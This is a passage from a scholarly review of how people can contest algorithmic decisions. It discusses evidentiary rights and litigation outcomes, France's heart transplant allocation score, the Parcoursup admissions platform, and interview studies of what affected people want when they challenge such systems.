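Zhou and Joachims also considered what would happen if everyone shared their justifications. Many of the justifications contradicted each other, but this doesn't prove that the operator is dishonest, because honest justifications simplify how the system works and so can contradict each other too. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious level of contradiction that would separate honest operators from dishonest ones. They conclude that measures of the whole system's performance may be a better test of its fairness. This seriously limits any framework built around individual challenges, since a discriminatory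 system could give thousands of people a plausible answer each.

### Access to evidence

Most of Marie's arguments depend on information the lender holds. For example, she cannot cite the 200 similar applicants unless somebody tells her about them. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people therefore need rights to evidence as well as explanations. Someone refused a loan should be able to check the data about them, test whether different data would change the result, and compare their treatment with that of similar applicants.

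Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail. A person may receive no reason for the decision, or a reason but no evidence with which to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or they may reach an appeal body that has no clear standards. They may also win and find that nobody corrects the decision. Agreed norms would help most with the lack of standards, but they would not give Marie access to the lender's files or force the lender to act on the result.

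The main right Stewart proposes is "counterfactual interrogation", which would let Marie submit altered versions of her application and see whether the result changed, without the lender having to reveal how its model works. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would do this for her.

Freiesleben and colleagues' analysis suggests that such tests give only limited support to a challenge. Suppose Marie finds that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. This is odd enough to suggest that the model is wrong about some applicants similar to her, but it may still be right about her. An error in her own data would be a much stronger reason to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to the kinds of evidence they describe. Stewart thinks that evidentiary rights could extend existing enforcement regimes in some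 areas, but that other areas would need new legislation or a new interpretation of the law.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, from 19 countries and dating from 2012 to 2025, to see where challenges fail. Courts, regulators or settlements had resolved 120 of them. People who had at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Of the eight cases that failed despite access, six were against online platforms, which a US law, Section 230, protected from liability.

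Stewart warns that these figures almost certainly reflect which disputes reach litigation, and do not show that access causes success. The coding is also a problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of their cases.

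In one of the successful cases, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023. By examining results across many job applicants, the agency showed that the company's software systematically screened out older people, a pattern that an applicant could not have found from their own rejection alone.

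## Donor hearts, university places and what people want when they contest

Since January 2018 France has used an algorithm to rank everyone waiting for a heart transplant. When a donor heart becomes available, the Agence de la biomédecine, the state agency that allocates organs, offers it to patients in the order of their scores. Henin studied this system with the agency's staff. The agency publishes the rules, so people can see how the score is calculated, but a patient low on the list can still ask whether the rules are right.

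### The system before 2018

Hearts used to go first to patients in immediate danger, who had national priority, and then to transplant teams by distance, starting with local teams, then regional ones, then the rest of the country. Richard Dorent, Benoit Audry and Christian Jacquelinet of the agency, writing with Henin in Réveillère's conference proceedings, report that the teams allocated half the hearts by their own local rules.

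Doctors usually obtained the national priority for patients because of the treatment they were receiving, such as a drip of drugs to strengthen the heartbeat or a temporary pump. But treatment was a poor guide to a patient's risk of dying. According to the Agence de la biomédecine's *Guide du Score Cœur* (2023), a quarter of the patients with priority were at low risk, while a third of those at high risk had no priority. Local allocation also made it hard to match donors and recipients, because on any given day most centres had too few candidates of each blood group.

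The agency has four goals for allocating hearts. Allocation should be fair to patients with different profiles and to regions with different needs, and efficient, so that the community gets the greatest expected benefit from the hearts. It should also be transparent, with criteria as objective as possible, and feasible given the logistics of removing and transplanting a heart.

### How the score works

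As of June 2023, the calculation had four stages. The first was a risk index from 0 to 40, which estimated how likely an adult was to die while waiting. It used three blood measurements, which reflect the state of the heart, kidneys and liver, and whether the patient was on ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body. The agency derived the formula from data on patients who joined the list between 2010 and 2013.

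The second stage turns the patient's situation into points:

| Patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Adult, scored by the risk index | 0–775 or 826–1,051 |
| Child, not urgent | 776–825 |
| Adult with an expert exception | up to 900 |
| Child with an expert exception | 1,051–1,151 |

A child who is not urgent therefore starts above every adult in the lower band and below the adults in the upper one.

The third stage compares the patient with the donor. Patients keep all their points if the donor is up to 15 years younger or up to 40 years older than they are. Beyond those limits they lose a growing share, and they lose them all if the donor is more than 40 years younger or more than 65 years older. If the donor is 20, a 65-year-old with 1,000 points drops to zero, while a 30-year-old with 400 points keeps them all and ranks higher, despite being in less danger.

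This stage also screens out hearts of the wrong blood group or size, and adults whose predicted chance of surviving a year after the transplant is below 50%. If no donor would bring an adult above 50%, the patient's file shows "ineligible for transplant", and the medical team has to tell the patient or the family. The fourth stage adjusts the points for the travel time between the two hospitals.

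The most recent official statement of the rules is the Agence de la biomédecine's *French Heart Allocation Policy Handbook* (2025).

### What the analysis explains

Dorent, Henin and their co-authors measured which components of the score matter most in practice, since this may not be clear from the rules alone. They used the candidates on the waiting list between January 2018 and December 2020. For each component, they took the average points of the candidates who ranked first and subtracted the average of all the others. They expressed the gap in standard deviations so that components on different scales could be compared. Medical urgency had the largest effect, followed by the match between donor and recipient, geography, and the risk that the transplant would fail.

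Transplant failure comes last in an average over all candidates, which is a poor measure of a rule that affects only a few of them. The agency says that very few patients fall below the 50% threshold with every donor, but for those patients the rule decides the outcome.

The team also examined whether the score treated groups differently. They gave every candidate the same value of one characteristic, for example by treating them all as women, and recalculated the average score. Sex, blood group and underlying disease made little difference, but children scored far higher than adults. The test for sex changes only a patient's recorded sex, so it would miss a disadvantage that reached women through something else in the file, such as body size or blood results.

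The team had expected the result for children because it followed from the rules for matching ages. A 10-year-old keeps all their points when the donor is 45, while a 55-year-old loses some when the donor is 30. This rule explains the children's advantage, but to justify the rule, the agency would need a reason for putting children first. It could argue that children have more years to gain, which fits its goal of efficiency, or that they have had less of life so far, which is a view about fairness. An adult who lost a heart to a child could accept the whole analysis and still reject both arguments.

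The same goes for how much weight to give medical urgency. As with the kidney queue, treating the sickest first can conflict with getting the most benefit from each organ, and the agency's guide doesn't rank its goals of fairness and efficiency.

Other rules are easier to justify. Under the French rules, adults of blood group A cannot receive hearts from group O donors, although the hearts are medically compatible. Group O patients can only receive group O hearts, so without this restriction they would have fewer chances than everyone else. Most people who care about equal access would probably accept this justification.

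A claim of efficiency also needs evidence about results. The Agence de la biomédecine (2022) compared the periods before and after the change:

| | 2015–2017 | 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 2.2 months | 2.7 months |
| Died or left the list because they got worse, within a year | 12% | 14% |

These figures are disappointing for a system meant to direct hearts to those in danger, but they don't show that the score caused the change. The uncertainty ranges for the two percentages overlap, and Covid-19 disrupted transplants in 2020. The figures also leave out how long recipients lived after the transplant, which matters just as much for efficiency.

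### Who can challenge the score

A donor heart doesn't stay usable long enough for an appeal, so a patient has no practical way to dispute who gets a particular one. But doctors can ask for an exception when the risk index understates a patient's danger, for example because a blood clot has formed in an implanted heart pump. An expert reviews the request and can grant 900 points at once or have them build up evenly over one to three months.

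This is close to a challenge in Henin and Le Métayer's sense, because the doctor uses the purpose of the index to argue against its result. But the patient depends on a doctor to make the request, and the agency limits exceptions to a list of clinical situations. The Agence de la biomédecine (2025) reported that the share of adult transplants made through exceptions was tending to rise. The index may be missing more of the patients in danger, or transplant teams may have become better at obtaining exceptions.

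Professionals have also changed the rules themselves. Since April 2019, adults on ECMO have lost points from the thirteenth day and had none by the sixteenth, because the agency wanted to limit how long patients stay on the machine. A patient whose score falls to zero on day 16 is not necessarily any less ill, though the policy may still be sound. Its justification concerns how doctors should use ECMO in general, much as a lender's default target concerns all its loans together. In January 2020 the agency helped stable patients with an implanted pump for the left side of the heart by raising them to 750 points for every fifth heart offered.

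Patients played a smaller part in the system's adoption. Dorent, Henin and their co-authors attribute it to the agency's determination and the doctors' support, and write that patients have so far accepted the system more implicitly than explicitly. Silence is weak evidence of acceptance, since patients may not know how the score works or may not want to criticise the people treating them. In its *Appel à candidatures pour le sous-groupe score cœur*, the Agence de la biomédecine later invited patients and other health service users from associations to join a working group on the score from early 2025.

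The rules for allocating organs also have legal force. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a ministerial order in France's official journal updated a text from 1996 and recognised national allocation by a score weighted for distance. An allocation that follows the order is lawful, so a patient who thinks the order itself is unfair has to appeal to some other norm. The French university admissions system shows that such an appeal can go badly.

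### University places: merit against legality

French students apply for most first-year courses through a national platform, Parcoursup, which replaced an earlier one in 2018. Each course ranks its applicants, and a central algorithm then sends offers in that order. Under the earlier platform, oversubscribed courses often drew lots between equally good candidates. Tajouri and colleagues note that France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found in December 2017 that these draws had no legal basis.

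Parcoursup's designers had to deal with a conflict between norms. The computer scientist Claire Mathieu, who worked on the platform with Hugo Gimbert, describes it in Réveillère's proceedings. Regional education authorities could set a minimum share of offers for students on scholarships and a maximum share for students from outside the region. For a 5% minimum, the software moves scholarship students up a course's ranking until there is at least one in the first 20 places, two in the first 40, and so on. But if the minimum for scholarship students is 10%, the maximum for outsiders is 5% and all the scholarship students are outsiders, no ranking can satisfy both rules.

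Mathieu and Gimbert decided that this was not their choice to make and referred it to the legislators, who gave priority to the scholarship rule. Henin and Le Métayer's framework needs such rankings, and here the legislators had the authority to make one and did so before any applicant was affected. They could do so because both norms were already written as percentages.

Rejected applicants rely on an unwritten norm. According to Tajouri and colleagues, they complain that Parcoursup breaks a promise of meritocracy, that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. They seldom dispute that the system is legal. The authorities answer that it complies with data protection law and the 2018 law that created it. This answer is a justification in Henin and Le Métayer's sense because it appeals to a norm outside the system, but it doesn't address the applicants' complaint, which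 appeals to a different outside norm.

Ranking the norms would not help much. Officials would put the law first, and a tool that followed their ranking would always reject the applicants' main argument. The framework could help more by making the argument about merit precise, because that argument contains two different claims. Suppose a course has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 300 of them excellent. Even if it admits only excellent students, it has to reject 200 of them. The claim that every excellent student deserves a place is an objection to the number of places, and reviewing one rejection cannot resolve it. Mathieu similarly says that the main problems lie in higher education rather than in the algorithm.

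An applicant could instead claim that the course admitted someone with a weaker record. A reviewer could check that only against a definition of merit, and criteria vary between universities and even between departments. Some courses rank applicants by hand and others use local algorithms. The designers published the central algorithm and its code in May 2018, but this was of little use for checking such a claim because the courses judge the applicants.

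The volume of complaints makes individual answers difficult. Rejected or waitlisted applicants can appeal to a regional commission, which received about 23,000 appeals in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023. They can also write to the head of a course or the president of a university. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 such requests, and answering 1,000 individually would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Universities may send standard replies written by their legal and academic staff.

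Standard replies can also be misleading. Tajouri and colleagues take an example from Allouch and Espagno-Abadie's 2024 book on challenges to Parcoursup. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie state that the regulations prohibit selecting master's students by their grades, but the director of a master's programme in law told them that selection is based on grades in practice. The platform for master's courses then records a rejected applicant's level as "satisfactory", whereas those admitted were "excellent". One woman who wanted to become a notary had a very respectable record and relevant internships, and felt that the course had ignored her motivation and career plan.

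If she could have shown how the course actually selected applicants, she might have had a strong case under legality, the authorities' own norm. An honest explanation of the selection would have helped her more than another justification.

Tajouri and colleagues conclude that applicants need a real dialogue with the people who decide, and they want designers to build the technical means for it. They recognise that French universities are short of staff and money. Dialogue could reveal a hidden criterion or an overlooked internship, but it wouldn't create more places.

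### What people ask for

The heart and university cases show what institutions offer. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked what people would want. They interviewed 21 people for about an hour each. All had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Seven had low knowledge of AI, seven medium and seven high.

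The interviews used a system that Amsterdam had proposed in 2019 to estimate how likely a reported property was to be an illegal holiday rental. The city had not deployed it by January 2024. Each participant received a fictional letter from their own city, which accused them of renting illegally, warned of penalties of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet about the system, with a list of the features that had raised their risk. The largest contributions were +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

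All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which they couldn't learn from the list of features. One asked for the concrete reasoning and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Many wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had broken it. This is good support for Henin and Le Métayer's distinction, which Yurrita and colleagues cite. The participants also planned to use the reason to decide whether to object, so a justification provided only after an appeal would come too late.

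But some people who receive such a letter need more than a norm. Participants imagined three situations: they had broken the rules, they had rented the property with a licence, or they had not rented it at all. In the last situation, the owner accepts that unlicensed rentals are illegal and disputes only what happened. The owner needs to see the city's evidence and must prove that no rental took place, which is difficult. This was the only situation in which some participants began to question the system itself.

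How much they wanted to know about the system depended on their background. Those with little knowledge of AI were mostly uninterested in how it worked, because they did not see how they could use the information. People with more knowledge asked about the data, privacy and bias. Only those with experience of fairness in AI wanted details of the model and its development to use in their objections. So a single explanation would probably be too technical for some and not detailed enough for others, which fits Henin and Le Métayer's earlier work on tailoring explanations to their users.

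Most participants preferred a human reviewer, whom they expected to listen and to handle unclear cases. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose another reason, that people expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also preferred human reviewers more strongly. If they are right, the preference reflects what gives people hope of winning and is little evidence of which kind of reviewer makes fewer mistakes.

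People may also want a human to be involved earlier. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment, treats the option of a human evaluation from the start and a human review after rejection as separate features. Some of Yurrita and colleagues' participants wanted something like the first. One thought the city's own employees should contest the system's result before sending any letter, and another wanted officials to contact the owner and discuss the reasons before issuing a warning. Participants generally felt that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. A framework that begins with a person's challenge still leaves that work to the person.

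Many participants also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and knew of similar cases. Software can supply arguments, but it doesn't remove the imbalance between a homeowner and a city government, which is likely to be worse for poorer people. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services in the United States and India, found that people needed an explanation of a refusal but often could not act on it, because they were afraid to contest or lacked legal knowledge. It also questions whether human review is enough to make such decisions accountable. Yurrita and colleagues' participants all had university degrees and were responding to an imaginary letter, so their interviews probably understate these obstacles. A few admitted that they would not have read the information sheet outside the study.

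Participants generally wanted to settle their own case first, and thought that people could challenge the system more effectively as a group. A group could compare cases to find repeated errors, and experts in it could help take the matter to the press or to politicians. The working group on the heart score lets patients' associations argue about the rules before the next patient is ranked. Parcoursup's applicants mostly appeal one at a time, and even a successful appeal does not change the criteria.
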